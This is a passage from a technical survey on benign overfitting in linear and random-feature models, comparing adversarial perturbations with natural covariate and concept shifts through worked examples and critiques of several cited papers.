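*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion for a linear classifier. Each input is μ or −μ, depending on its class, plus a noise vector with d independent components of roughly unit size. A small constant fraction η of the labels is wrong. The classifier is fit by adversarial training, in which gradient descent minimizes the loss on adversarially perturbed training inputs. It fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still has near-optimal error rates both with and without an attack. When the ​perturbation is bounded in Euclidean length, the error rate without an attack approaches η if the length of μ grows faster than d^{1/4}.

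The two theorems differ in how dense the data are. Chen and colleagues require d to be at least of order n² log n, so the sample size n is smaller than √d. Two typical inputs are then a distance of order √d apart, while the adversary's budget stays below a constant. The adversary therefore cannot move a test input close to a mislabeled example, and covering the data distribution with balls of constant radius would take far more balls than there are examples.

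The difference from Hao and Zhang's theorem has more to do with the built-in penalty. They attribute the difference to a low noise level, which is correct if the noise is measured against κ, although the fraction of wrong labels in the classification model does not shrink. The d noise components have a total variance of order d, so the minimum-norm interpolator of the same data would have a κ of order d/n, which is at least of order n log n. Labels of ±1 have a variance of at most 1, far below the κ that the noise is required to exceed. Chen and colleagues study a different estimator, so the comparison only indicates orders of magnitude.

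In regression, such a penalty would ruin the predictions. Chen and colleagues also require d to be at least a large constant times n‖μ‖², which makes κ larger than the variance along μ, so the interpolator would shrink the weight on the signal to a small fraction of its proper value. This does not hurt a classifier, because shrinking all predictions leaves their signs unchanged. The classifier needs a score that is large relative to the length of its weights. A simple stand-in is the classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Up to constants, its score on a fresh input is n‖μ‖² and its weights have length √(nd), so a Euclidean attack needs a budget of about √(n/d) × ‖μ‖² to flip the prediction. When ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^{1/4}, this threshold grows without limit and eventually exceeds the permitted budget, which stays bounded.

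## When does a natural shift raise the loss, and when does it not?

Near-orthogonality keeps a fresh input from exposing the noise an interpolator has stored, and Hao and colleagues argue that this remains true under a natural shift. An adversary computes its perturbation from the fitted weights, so the perturbation contains information about the training data. A natural shift contains no such information and does not come from a search over each sample's low-variance features.

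For a linear model, the formulas for the fitted weights turn this argument into a number. Let the test input be x + δ, where δ is independent of everything else and has variance d_j along direction j. On a high-variance direction the fitted weight has a noise error of about σ²/(nλ_j), as in ordinary least squares, and the displacement multiplies it by d_j. On the low-variance directions, the stored noise is a sum of n terms along z_1, …, z_n, and the mean square of δ'z_i is λ_{k+1}d_{k+1} + λ_{k+2}d_{k+2} + … . The displacement therefore raises the noise part of the excess loss by about

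σ² × [(d_1/λ_1 + … + d_k/λ_k)/n + n(λ_{k+1}d_{k+1} + λ_{k+2}d_{k+2} + …)/τ²].

If the displacement varies as much as the data in every direction, so that d_j = λ_j, the bracket becomes k/n + n/R_k, which is the noise term without a shift. The shift therefore only doubles the noise term, which still goes to zero under benign overfitting.

Independence alone does not guarantee that a natural shift is mild, because it puts no limit on d_j. Any such claim must also limit the size of the shift. In the two-feature model with fitted weights (1, 3), an independent displacement of the second feature with standard deviation 0.1 adds 0.09 to the loss, the same as a deliberate displacement of 0.1.

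### The two assumptions of Hao and colleagues

The first assumption of Hao and colleagues is that the displacement δ is independent of the input x and of the label noise. The condition they write out is weaker and requires only zero correlation. Zero correlation is enough for a linear model, but their model first applies a nonlinear transformation to x + δ, so it needs the full independence that their definition of the loss imposes.

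The second assumption limits size. It uses a constant that the paper calls τ; call it s, since τ already stands for the total low-variance variance. The displacement's variance may not exceed s along any direction. Beyond that, the limits differ between the two groups of directions, which the paper separates at an eigenvalue of about 1/n of the total variance:

- on the low-variance directions, the largest d_j may be at most s times the largest λ_j in that group;
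- on the high-variance directions, the sum of the ratios d_j/λ_j may be at most s, or at most sn.

Hao and colleagues give the last limit as s in the formal assumption but as sn in the discussion that follows. The submission history lists only one version of the paper, from March 2024, so there is no revision to show which is correct. They probably meant sn. High-variance directions add σ²/n times the sum of the ratios, which is sσ²/n if the limit is s and sσ² if it is sn, and the paper's upper bound on the shifted loss contains a term of exactly sσ².

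Under these assumptions, Hao and colleagues study minimum-norm interpolation on random nonlinear features. They require the input dimension p to be at least n⁴ and the model to have at least p features. The excess loss goes to zero without a shift, but stays above a constant multiple of sσ² under the worst permitted shift. One part of this lower bound shrinks as the model gets wider, and the rest is proportional to the share of the total variance in low-variance directions.

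It may seem odd that a displacement of limited size can do lasting damage to an estimator whose loss otherwise vanishes. The explanation is that the limit on the low-variance directions compares only the largest values. A displacement may have variance sλ_{k+1} along every one of them, including directions in which the data vary far less than that. Substituting this into the formula for the linear model gives an extra loss of

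sσ² × n/r_k,

where a displacement proportional to the data's own variance would give sσ² × n/R_k. Benign overfitting forces n/R_k to zero, but it only requires r_k to be at least a constant multiple of n. So n/r_k can stay constant, and then the extra loss does too.

The displacement in the proof is of this flat kind. Its variance along each of the nearly p low-variance directions is s/n times the total variance of the input. Its total variance is therefore at least sp/(2n) times that of the input, which is at least sn³/2 times under the requirement p ≥ n⁴. With n = 100 and s = 1, that is a factor of half a million. Hao and colleagues describe the permitted shifts as comparable to the input in their eigenvalues, citing measurements on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, but comparable eigenvalues evidently do not imply comparable lengths. The proof also approximates the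 model's response to δ by a first-order expansion around x, which is hard to justify when δ is hundreds of times longer than x.

Another problem is that the proof does not fit the first of the paper's two examples. In that example, one direction has variance 1, and about n⁵ others each have variance of order n^{−21/5}. The size limit allows a displacement variance of order sn^{−21/5} along these low-variance directions, but the proof uses one of order sn^{−1/5}, which is n⁴ times too large. In a linear model, the permitted displacements would add only about sσ²/n⁴ to the loss, because r_k is of order n⁵, so the loss would still vanish. The second example, with λ_j = j^{−5/6}, does fit the proof, because its largest low-variance eigenvalue is of order n^{−1/6}, as large as the proof needs, and r_k is of order n.

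Under natural shifts, benign overfitting therefore leads to the lasting loss only when the low-variance directions differ a lot in variance and the shift does not depend on those differences.

### Beneficial and malignant shifts

An independent displacement can only add variance, but Mallinar and colleagues also let the target distribution have less variance than the source. They assume the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, so the shift only changes the variance along the jth eigenvector from λ_j to some t_j.

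The shift leaves the weight error unchanged, so it multiplies direction j's share of the excess loss by t_j/λ_j. Up to constants, the noise term is the bracket above with t_j in place of d_j. In the simplest case, the shift scales the variance of every high-variance direction by a_H and that of every low-variance direction by a_L, and the noise term becomes

σ²(a_H k/n + a_L n/R_k).

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the excess loss is lower on the target than on the source, and malignant if it is higher. A shift is malignant when both factors are above 1 and beneficial when both are below 1. When one is above and the other below, the result depends on which of the two terms is larger. The terms are equal at R_k = n²/k. Far above this value, where overparameterization is severe, the many low-variance directions dilute the stored noise so much that the high-variance directions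 account for most of the loss. Below it, where overparameterization is mild, the stored noise accounts for most of the loss.

The same shift can therefore be beneficial in one regime and malignant in the other. The following values are for n = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Shift | Severe (R_k = 1,000,000) | Mild (R_k = 20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| High-variance directions halved, low-variance doubled | 0.007 | 0.105 |
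| High-variance directions doubled, low-variance halved | 0.021 | 0.045 |

The multiplication by a_H and a_L is exact, since it follows from the formula e'Σ_T e. Only the sizes of the two terms are approximate. The prediction about which shifts help is therefore reliable when one term is clearly larger and unreliable near R_k = n²/k. Mallinar and colleagues also report both kinds of shift in experiments with image data.

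Severe overparameterization reduces the effect of shifts in the low-variance directions, but a large enough relative increase in their variance still raises the loss substantially. At R_k = 1,000,000, those directions contribute 0.001 to the test loss before the shift. If their variance grows a thousandfold, they contribute 1, as much as the noise in a new label. Such a shift can be small in absolute terms. For example, a standard deviation of 0.001 in the training data would only need to rise to about 0.03 in the target data.

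### Targets with different directions

There is no reason to expect real shifts to preserve eigenvectors. Two instruments that agreed closely in the training data may later drift independently, or a feature may become correlated with others it was previously uncorrelated with. Tang and colleagues drop the requirement that eigenvectors be preserved and allow any target distribution with a finite second moment.

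Their bound for the noise term has the same form as before. In place of a_H stands tr(Σ_H⁻¹Σ_{T,H})/k, where Σ_H and Σ_{T,H} are the source and target matrices restricted to the high-variance directions of the source. When the eigenvectors agree, this is the average of the ratios t_j/λ_j. In place of a_L stands

tr(Σ_LΣ_{T,L})/tr(Σ_L²),

with L for the low-variance directions. Correlations that the target introduces between the two groups do not appear. They can matter only by a constant factor, because for any covariance matrix e'Σ_T e is at most twice the sum of what the two groups would contribute separately.

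The theorem applies to ridge regression and, with a penalty of zero, to the minimum-norm interpolator. It assumes that

- the source inputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's;
- the eigenvalues of X_L X_L', after adding the penalty, lie within a constant factor of each other with high probability;
- n is smaller than r_k but larger than a polynomial in k, in λ_1/λ_k and in 1 + (τ + penalty)/λ_k.

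The penalty, which is unscaled here, also adds to τ in the definitions of r_k and R_k. The number of examples needed grows at a rate between linear and cubic in k, depending on how much the target differs from the source along the high-variance directions.

Tang and colleagues stress that the source must spread its low-variance part over far more than n directions to dilute the stored noise, but the target need not spread its variance at all, because only the overall magnitude matters. Take the earlier example with n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and 100,000 low-variance directions that share a total variance of 10. The stored noise adds 0.01 to the excess loss. Suppose the target puts the entire variance of 10 on one of these directions, fixed before training. The factor tr(Σ_LΣ_{T,L})/tr(Σ_L²) is still 1, and the stored noise still adds 0.01 on average, because the squared weight error along any one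 direction is only about 0.001 and the target multiplies it by 10. If the target instead put the same variance along θ̂_L itself, it would add about 1,000.

The signal needs separate treatment. The main theorem bounds the bias on the target by the bias on the source times

[largest variance ratio on the high-variance directions] + (n/r_k) × [largest target variance on the low-variance directions / largest source variance there],

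up to a constant. Since n/r_k can be very small, Tang and colleagues conclude that overparameterization makes the bias robust to shifts in the low-variance directions.

That conclusion is sound if the true weights are zero on the low-variance directions. Shrinkage then leaves an error on each training example, the interpolator stores the error along z_i just as it stores noise, and the factor n/r_k appears for the same reason as in the flat displacement. But the printed bound appears to fail when part of the signal lies on the low-variance directions. The fit misses nearly all of that part, and the missing weights add θ_L'Σ_{T,L}θ_L to the target loss. No factor n/r_k reduces this term, so overparameterization gives no protection for that part of the signal. For example, suppose n = 1,000, the whole signal lies on a million low-variance directions of equal variance, and the target has a thousand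 times as much variance along each of them. The bias then rises about a thousandfold, while the printed factor rises only from about 1 to about 2.

When the signal lies on the high-variance directions, a shift can raise the excess loss by a constant factor, but the loss still falls at the rate 1/n, provided that k stays constant, R_k grows at least as fast as n², the factors for the shift stay bounded, and τ plus the penalty grows no faster than √n. Tang and colleagues simulated this case with 10 directions of variance 1, n² directions of variance n^{−1.5} and random target covariances. They set either the factor for the low-variance directions or the largest ratio on the high-variance ones to 5, 25 or 100. Larger shifts gave larger losses, but every curve of loss against n had a slope near −1 on logarithmic axes.

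### When the target varies where the training data did not

The rate changes when the target has substantial variance along directions in which the source had almost none. Tang and colleagues prove this with a construction. The source has k directions of variance 1 and about √n further directions, each with variance of about 1/√n and a true weight of zero.

If the target has no variance there either, ridge regression with an unscaled penalty of √n has an excess loss of order 1/n. If instead the target has variance 1 in every direction, the noise term at the same penalty never falls below a constant multiple of σ². No other penalty brings the excess loss below a constant multiple of

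min(‖θ‖², σ²)/√n.

The lower bound holds for all large n with at least some fixed probability.

The exponent comes from a tradeoff between noise and shrinkage. Ignoring constants, let P be the penalty. Along a low-variance direction, the n examples have a total variance of n × 1/√n = √n, so the noise contributes σ²√n/(√n + P)² to the squared weight. With √n such directions, each of variance 1 in the target, the noise adds σ²n/(√n + P)² to the target loss. This is σ²/4 at P = √n. It is small only when P is much larger than √n, and it is then about σ²n/P².

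But the penalty also shrinks the weights on the high-variance directions by a fraction of about P/n, which adds ‖θ‖²P²/n² to the loss. With ‖θ‖ and σ both equal to 1, the two contributions to the loss are equal at P = n^{3/4}, where each is 1/√n. For n = 10,000, the best penalty is about 1,000 and the excess loss is about 0.02. A single penalty cannot completely suppress the low-variance weights without also shrinking the others, because the fraction by which ridge regression shrinks a weight depends only on the variance of its direction, and here the variances differ by a factor of only √n.

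This failure can occur without interpolation. The construction has only about k + √n directions with variance, far fewer than n, so least squares has a unique solution and does not fit the training data exactly. The estimator's excess loss on the target is still about σ² (again ignoring constants), because the noise in each of the √n low-variance weights has variance σ²/√n.

Principal component regression avoids the conflict because it sets the low-variance weights to zero instead of shrinking them. In the same construction, Tang and colleagues show that its excess loss is of order 1/n even though the target varies equally in every direction. The procedure uses one half of the data to estimate the k high-variance directions and the other half to run least squares on them. Its loss has two parts. One is the usual noise of a regression on k features, σ² × tr(Σ_H⁻¹Σ_{T,H})/n. The other comes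 from errors in the estimated directions, and is proportional to

‖θ‖² × (λ_1/λ_k)² × [largest eigenvalue of Σ_T] × Δ²,

where Δ is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and the true high-variance subspace.

The result requires Δ to be small. For this, the source's high- and low-variance directions must have well-separated variances, and its total variance divided by λ_1 must be small compared with n. The bound on Δ is proportional to λ_1/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) times the square root of (total variance/λ_1)/n, apart from a term for the confidence level. In the construction, the total variance is about k plus a constant, so Δ² is of order 1/n. Unlike benign overfitting, the result does not require the low-variance part to spread over many directions.

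Tang and colleagues simulated the construction with k = 10 and a noise variance of 0.1, using four ridge penalties: nearly zero, n^{1/2}, n^{3/4} and n. The loss fell like n^{−0.48} with the best penalty, n^{3/4}, and did not fall toward zero with some of the others. With principal component regression, the loss fell like n^{−0.99}.

The advantage depends on the assumption that the low-variance features do not influence the label. Suppose the true weights in the two-feature model are (1, 0.5) and principal component regression keeps only the first feature. Dropping the second adds 0.000025 to the loss on the source, which no test would detect, but 0.25 on a target where the second feature has variance 1. Least squares with 1,000 examples would do even worse on that target, because the noise in its second weight adds about 10 to the loss on average. Without further information, no method can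 do well here, because the training data contain little information about the second weight, which matters on the target.

The same assumption explains why these results are consistent with a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues, which Tang and colleagues cite. Under that theorem, ordinary maximum likelihood, here least squares, is the best possible method up to constants under covariate shift when there are more examples than features. Least squares has a loss of σ² tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_T)/n, which is about σ² in the construction, and principal component regression gets far below this. But the theorem concerns the worst case over all true weights, and principal component regression does badly when the true weights lie on the low-variance directions.

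A natural shift is thus harmless only if it stays small, relative to the training data's variance, along the directions in which that data barely varied. The ratios k/n and n/R_k determine how much the variance can grow before the loss rises substantially. Neither independence nor a short displacement guarantees that a shift is harmless.

### Reweighting and target data

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. This has no effect on an interpolator, because weights change how much each training error counts and an interpolator's training errors are all zero. Gradient descent therefore converges to the same solution with or without the weights. Tang and colleagues give this as one reason much of the theory concentrates on the plain minimum-norm interpolator.

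*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) proposes a two-step transfer method for minimum-norm interpolators, bounds its excess loss for finite samples and analyzes its trade-offs. Adding target data to the source data can in principle fill the gap described above, because target data vary along directions in which the source data do not.

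### When the labeling rule changes

All of these results assume that the source and target have the same true weights. A change in the true weights is called concept shift, and it causes a different kind of failure. The loss is then the squared distance, weighted by the covariance, between the fitted weights and the new true weights θ̃. Even a perfect estimate of the old weights has a loss of (θ − θ̃)'Σ_T(θ − θ̃). Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analyze ridge regression in this setting, with the number of features growing in proportion to the number of examples, n. Concept shift changes only the bias, not the noise term, and more training data can make predictions worse. With equal variance in every direction and the penalty that is best for the source, the loss rises steadily with n whenever θ'θ̃ is less than half of ‖θ‖².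 This threshold comes from comparing the loss with no data and with unlimited data. With no data, the fitted weights are zero and the loss is ‖θ̃‖². With unlimited data, the loss is ‖θ − θ̃‖². For example, if every weight falls to 0.4 of its old value, the loss is 0.16‖θ‖² with no data and 0.36‖θ‖² with unlimited data.

Low-variance directions also matter here because their weights take more data to learn. When Nguyen and colleagues made a strong enough change to only the weights on low-variance features, the loss fell with more data and then rose as the model began to learn relations that no longer held. When they made a strong change to the high-variance weights instead, the loss peaked at an intermediate sample size.

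A test that displaces inputs but keeps their old labels changes the labeling rule as well as the inputs, so the two kinds of shift are easy to confuse. If the input x and the displacement δ are independent and Gaussian, the best linear predictor of the old label from x + δ has weights (Σ + Σ_δ)⁻¹Σθ instead of θ. In a direction where the displacement varies as much as the data, the best weight is half the original.

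## Is it tuning to each example that makes the adversary harmful?

Hao and colleagues attribute the difference between adversarial and natural changes to the adversary computing a new perturbation for each input, which a natural shift does not do. The adversary also knows the fitted weights, and its budget limits only the length of a perturbation, so it can move an input in directions where the data barely vary. A linear model is simple enough that we can remove these advantages one at a time and compute how much each adds to the test loss.

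### One direction for every example

With the label held fixed, the perturbation that maximizes the loss at x is

δ(x) = α × sign(x'e) × θ̂/‖θ̂‖.

The adversary moves every input the same distance, either forward or backward along the direction of the fitted weights θ̂. The training data affect the move through θ̂, but the example under attack determines only which way it moves.

To find out what that sign is worth, suppose the adversary has to add the same vector, αθ̂/‖θ̂‖, to every input. Write g for √(e'Σe), the typical size of the prediction error before the attack, and h for α‖θ̂‖, the distance by which the attack moves a prediction. The error at x becomes x'e + h. Since x has mean zero, the average squared error is

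g² + h².

For Gaussian inputs, an adversary that also chooses the sign for each example raises the loss to about g² + 1.6gh + h². Tuning adds only the middle term, which makes the loss at most 80% higher than under the fixed displacement. Without the Gaussian assumption, the increase is at most 100%.

Hao and Zhang's theorem implicitly covers the fixed displacement. Their lower bound on the adversarial loss is the excess loss plus α² times the squared length of the weights, which equals g² + h² averaged over training labels. They prove that the adversarial loss diverges by showing that this bound diverges, so the theorem also holds for an adversary that chooses its displacement without seeing the test example. In their limit, g goes to zero and h to infinity, so the share of the loss that comes from tuning to each example vanishes.

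The fixed displacement has the form of a covariate shift, since it moves the mean of the inputs and depends on neither the test input nor its noise. Something like it could arise without an attacker. For example, if a lender scores applicants by a linear rule and the applicants learn the weights, they all have a reason to shift their features in the direction that raises the score.

### A worked example

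In this setup, the estimator is the minimum-norm interpolator of 100 training examples with Gaussian inputs. Five input directions have variance 1 and 10,000 have variance 0.0001, so the low-variance directions have a total variance of τ = 1. The noise variance is 1, and the true weight vector has length 1 and lies entirely in the five high-variance directions.

The built-in ridge penalty κ is τ/n = 0.01, which shrinks the high-variance weights by only about 1%. Noise in those five weights adds about 5/100 = 0.05 to the excess loss, and the noise stored on the low-variance directions adds about 100/10,000 = 0.01. Small-sample corrections bring the total to about 0.062. The stored noise has a squared length of about 96, slightly below the rough estimate nσ²/τ = 100, because the five high-variance weights fit some of the noise. With the signal included, the squared length of θ̂ is about 97.

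The table gives the average excess loss after various changes to the test inputs, with labels recomputed after each change. If the labels were kept fixed, the rows along θ̂ would change by about 2%, but doubling the variance would add about 1 to the loss, because even the correct prediction changes with the input.

| Change to the test inputs | Uses the fitted weights | Uses each input | Mean squared length | Excess loss |
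|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0.062 |
| Random direction | no | no | 0.01 | 0.062 |
| Directly away from the origin | no | yes | 0.01 | 0.067 |
| Along θ̂, the same for all inputs | yes | no | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Along θ̂, sign chosen for each input | yes | yes | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Independent displacement that doubles the variance in every direction | no | no | 6 | 0.12 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction | no | no | 100 | 1.0 |

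A perturbation of length 0.1 in a random direction adds about 0.0001 to the test loss. An adversary that sees each input but knows only the covariance matrix, not the training data or the weights, can do little better than lengthen the input, which scales up the existing error and adds 0.005. An adversary that knows the weights but doesn't see the input adds about 0.95, and letting it see the input as well adds another 0.39.

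An adversary can also have partial knowledge of the weights. Nearly all of θ̂ lies in the span of the low-variance parts z_1, …, z_100 of the training inputs, so an adversary who has those inputs but not their labels could choose a random direction in that span. This would add about 0.01 to the test loss, which is a hundred times as much as a fully random direction would add and about a hundredth of what an adversary who knows the weights could add.

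How much of the increase in loss comes from the direction and how much from the sign depends on the budget. At α = 0.01, the fixed displacement adds only 0.01, while choosing the sign for each test point adds 0.04. A small push in a fixed direction makes some errors larger and others smaller, and these effects cancel to first order. Choosing the sign prevents the cancellation. Below a budget of about 0.04, tuning therefore accounts for most of the increase in this example, but the loss at that budget is still only about 0.4.

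Tuning also does more harm under the definitions that let the adversary see the label noise, whose standard deviation of 1 is four times the typical prediction error. At α = 0.1, choosing the sign for each example adds about 1.6 to the test loss, and the displacement itself adds about 1.0.

### What a budget on length leaves out

The displacement that doubles the variance has 600 times the adversary's mean squared length but does far less harm. Five sixths of the larger displacement's squared length is in the high-variance directions, where the fitted weights are nearly correct. The adversary's displacement has length 0.1 and is almost entirely in the low-variance directions. The data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in those directions, so the adversary moves an input by ten standard deviations.

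Suppose the budget counted standard deviations instead. Divide the component of δ along each eigenvector by the data's standard deviation there, and let the resulting vector have length at most ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a perturbation changes the prediction error by at most ρg when the label moves with the input. An adversary that knows the weights and tunes the sign to each example then achieves a loss of

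g²(1 + 1.6ρ + ρ²)

for Gaussian inputs. For ρ = 1 this is 0.22 in the example. The loss is now a fixed multiple of the ordinary excess loss, so benign overfitting sends it to zero. The adversary has kept its knowledge and its tuning, and the divergence has gone.

The last row of the table shows the opposite change, a perturbation that uses neither knowledge nor tuning but ignores the data's variance. Independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction raises the loss to 1.0, the same as the fixed displacement along θ̂. The noise adds α²‖e‖² to the loss, so if its standard deviation stays constant as n grows and the true weights stay bounded, the loss diverges under Hao and Zhang's conditions.

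Knowing the weights lets the adversary do the same harm with a much smaller displacement. The noise needs a mean squared length of 100 to raise the loss as much as the adversary does with 0.01. This difference is decisive if the constraint limits total length. If the constraint instead limits the variance of an independent displacement in each direction separately, knowing the weights gives no advantage. Under a cap of v in every direction, no independent displacement adds more than v‖e‖² to the loss, and equal noise in all directions already reaches this maximum.

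Hao and colleagues make two main assumptions about natural shifts: independence and a limit on size. A displacement along θ̂ whose sign is set by a coin flip meets the first, because it has mean zero and is independent of the test input and the noise. But its variance of 0.01 along a low-variance direction is about 100 times the data's variance in that direction, so the size limit excludes it unless the constant in the limit is about 100.

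Dependence on the input is not harmful in itself either. Multiplying every input by √2 shifts each one by an amount that depends only on that input. This doubles the variance in every direction and gives an excess loss of 0.12, the same as an independent displacement that doubles the variance.

A natural shift will not line up with θ̂ by chance. In 10,005 dimensions, the probability that a random direction achieves a tenth of the squared effect of a fully aligned one is below one in 10²⁰⁰. The alignment has to come from a source with information about the fit, such as the applicants who know their lender's weights.

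### Random and partly random perturbations

The table's factor of 10,000 in squared length corresponds to a factor of 100 in length, which is the square root of the number of dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the same relation for classification, along with a range of intermediate cases. They draw a random subspace of m dimensions and let the adversary choose the best perturbation in it. When m = 1, the adversary can choose only how far to move and which of two opposite directions to take. Its choice is unrestricted when m equals the full dimension d.

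For linear classifiers with any number of classes, the shortest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace that changes the predicted class is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. With two classes, the shortest unrestricted perturbation points along the difference between the classes' weight vectors. An adversary restricted to the subspace can use only the projection of that difference, which keeps about √(m/d) of its length. The relation holds with high probability, up to constants that Fawzi and colleagues put between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250. The constants are much looser for a single random direction, because it may be almost perpendicular to the shortest unrestricted perturbation.

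An adversary confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted adversary's to have the same effect. In the regression example, a restricted adversary with a perturbation of length 0.1 can add about 0.01 to the loss through the fixed part of its displacement, a hundredth of what an unrestricted one could add at that length.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already computed the gap for one linear classifier. The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation stayed at 0.1 as the dimension grew. At 2,500 dimensions, the classifier's robustness to uniform random noise was at least 15 times as large.

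Fawzi and colleagues extend the relation to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat over the distances involved. They tested it on LeNet with small images and on two VGG networks with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each of 1,000 test images, they compared the length of the shortest successful perturbation in a random subspace with that of the shortest overall. The average ratio of the two lengths, divided by √(d/m), was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and every subspace size down to 1% of the dimensions. For the ImageNet networks √d was about 400, which explains why ordinary noise had to be plainly visible to change a prediction, while an adversarial perturbation did not.

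In these experiments the adversary searched the subspace anew for each image, so we can't separate the effect of its knowledge from the effect of tuning the perturbation to each image. The geometric argument for linear models did give accurate predictions for those networks.

### One perturbation for all images

In a nonlinear model, the most damaging direction can differ between inputs, so tuning the perturbation to each example might matter much more than in a linear model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested attacks without this tuning in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They searched for a single image-sized pattern that, when added to photographs, changes a network's prediction on most of them.

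Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm goes through a set of images repeatedly. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the prediction for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change it, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. They ran this on 10,000 training images for each of six ImageNet networks, then added each finished pattern to 50,000 validation images. No pixel value could change by more than 10, while the largest pixel value in an image averaged about 250. The patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predictions, depending on the network.

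An attack can change at most 100% of a network's predictions, so at that budget tuning could have added at most 6 percentage points for the most vulnerable network and 22 for the least. A small perturbation can therefore do serious damage without being specific to its image. Tuning could still be useful against those networks, because a tuned attack might have reached the same rates with much shorter perturbations.

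A fixed displacement can do less harm to a linear classifier with two classes. If it lowers every score, it can flip only positive predictions. When the scores are symmetric around zero, it flips exactly half as many predictions as a tuned adversary with the same budget. With a thousand classes this limit disappears, because a displacement can raise one class's score relative to all the others and so send almost every input to that class. The results for GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, fit this account, since the images it misclassified mostly ended up in a few dominant classes.

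*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the usual geometric explanation, which is that for most images the shortest direction to a decision boundary lies close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, where the algorithm finds its pattern. For a two-class linear model, that subspace is a single line, the direction of θ̂. The networks evidently had more than one such direction, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five almost orthogonal patterns for GoogLeNet by changing the order of the images.

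The adversary did not need to know a network's exact weights either. The pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the predictions of each of the other five networks. Across all pairs of different networks, the pattern computed for one changed between 39% and 74% of the other's predictions.

Transfer between models is hard to explain by stored label noise alone. In the regression example, suppose a second analyst fits the same model to 100 fresh examples. The noise in the two fits is independent, so the two weight vectors are almost perpendicular on the low-variance directions, and a displacement along the first adds only about 0.0001 to the loss of the second. Transfer requires some common source of error. The six networks had all learned from ImageNet, so they may have stored some of the same noise or come to rely on the same real features of photographs. The experiment cannot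 distinguish these two explanations.

### Worst-case shifts of the whole distribution

Attacking examples and shifting a distribution are less distinct than they seem. A common definition of a worst-case shift uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The Wasserstein distance of order q is the q-th root of the smallest possible average of t^q, where t is the distance each point moves. At infinite order, only the largest distance any point moves matters.

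With infinite order, the worst-case shift and the adversary do equal harm. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the largest expected loss over all distributions within distance α of the original equals the average adversarial loss with budget α. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. The worst-case shift does at least as much harm as the adversary because perturbing every input in the worst way within the budget produces a distribution within distance α. It does no more harm because every distribution within that distance can be reached by moving each input by at most α, which the adversary can also do.

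The adversarial loss exceeds the loss under a natural shift, as Hao and colleagues define it, partly because their set of permitted shifts contains only displacements that are independent of the input. If the set also includes displacements that depend on the input, choosing the worst perturbation for each input gives the same loss as choosing the worst distribution for all of them.

In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) hold labels fixed and start from the training sample. They prove that for any finite order q ≥ 2, the worst-case squared loss equals an adversarial loss in which each example has its own budget t_i. Only the average of t_i^q is limited, to at most α^q, so the adversary can perturb some examples more than others.

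At q = 2 the worst case has a simple form, the square of

root mean squared error + α‖θ̂‖

for a Euclidean budget. The adversary achieves it by making each example's budget proportional to the error already there. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) also derives a closed form for linear regression at this order, in that case for shifts of the population distribution. Applied to test inputs with noiseless labels, the formula gives (g + h)², which is about 1.5 in the worked example. Moving the budget between examples therefore gains only 0.1 over the ordinary adversary's 1.4. And since (g + h)² is at most 2(g² + h²), even this more elaborate tuning can never do more than double the loss of a fixed displacement along θ̂.

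Below order 2, the choice of examples does become decisive, because an adversary can cause unlimited loss by moving a tiny fraction of the inputs very far. Stefansson and colleagues exclude these orders for this reason. If the adversary moves a fraction w of the inputs by a distance D along θ̂, the mean qth power of the distance moved is wD^q, and the added loss is about wD²‖θ̂‖². If w shrinks as D grows so that this mean stays at α^q, the added loss is α^q D^(2−q)‖θ̂‖², which grows without bound when q is below 2. With labels fixed, this happens for every nonzero weight vector, including the true one, so the infinite loss is not evidence of overfitting.

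The Wasserstein distance of order 2 also allows natural shifts to be compared with the adversary's. For the Gaussian inputs of the worked example, the smallest shift that doubles the variance in every direction multiplies each input by √2. This moves the inputs by a root mean square distance of about 1, ten times the adversary's budget of 0.1. Doubling the variance gives an excess loss of 0.12, whereas the worst shift at the same distance gives about 100. A guarantee against every shift within a given Wasserstein distance therefore covers cases far worse than a proportional change in the data, and it can be correspondingly pessimistic about natural shifts.

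### Where an adversarial shift moves the inputs

Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, analyzes an adversarial shift in which each input moves step by step up the gradient of its expected loss. The fitted weights stay fixed, and the labels always follow the true weights. In regression with noise of variance 1, the expected loss at x is 1 + (x'e)², where e is the difference between the fitted and true weights, and its gradient is 2(x'e)e. A step of size γ therefore multiplies the component of x along e by 1 + 2γ‖e‖² and leaves the components orthogonal to e unchanged.

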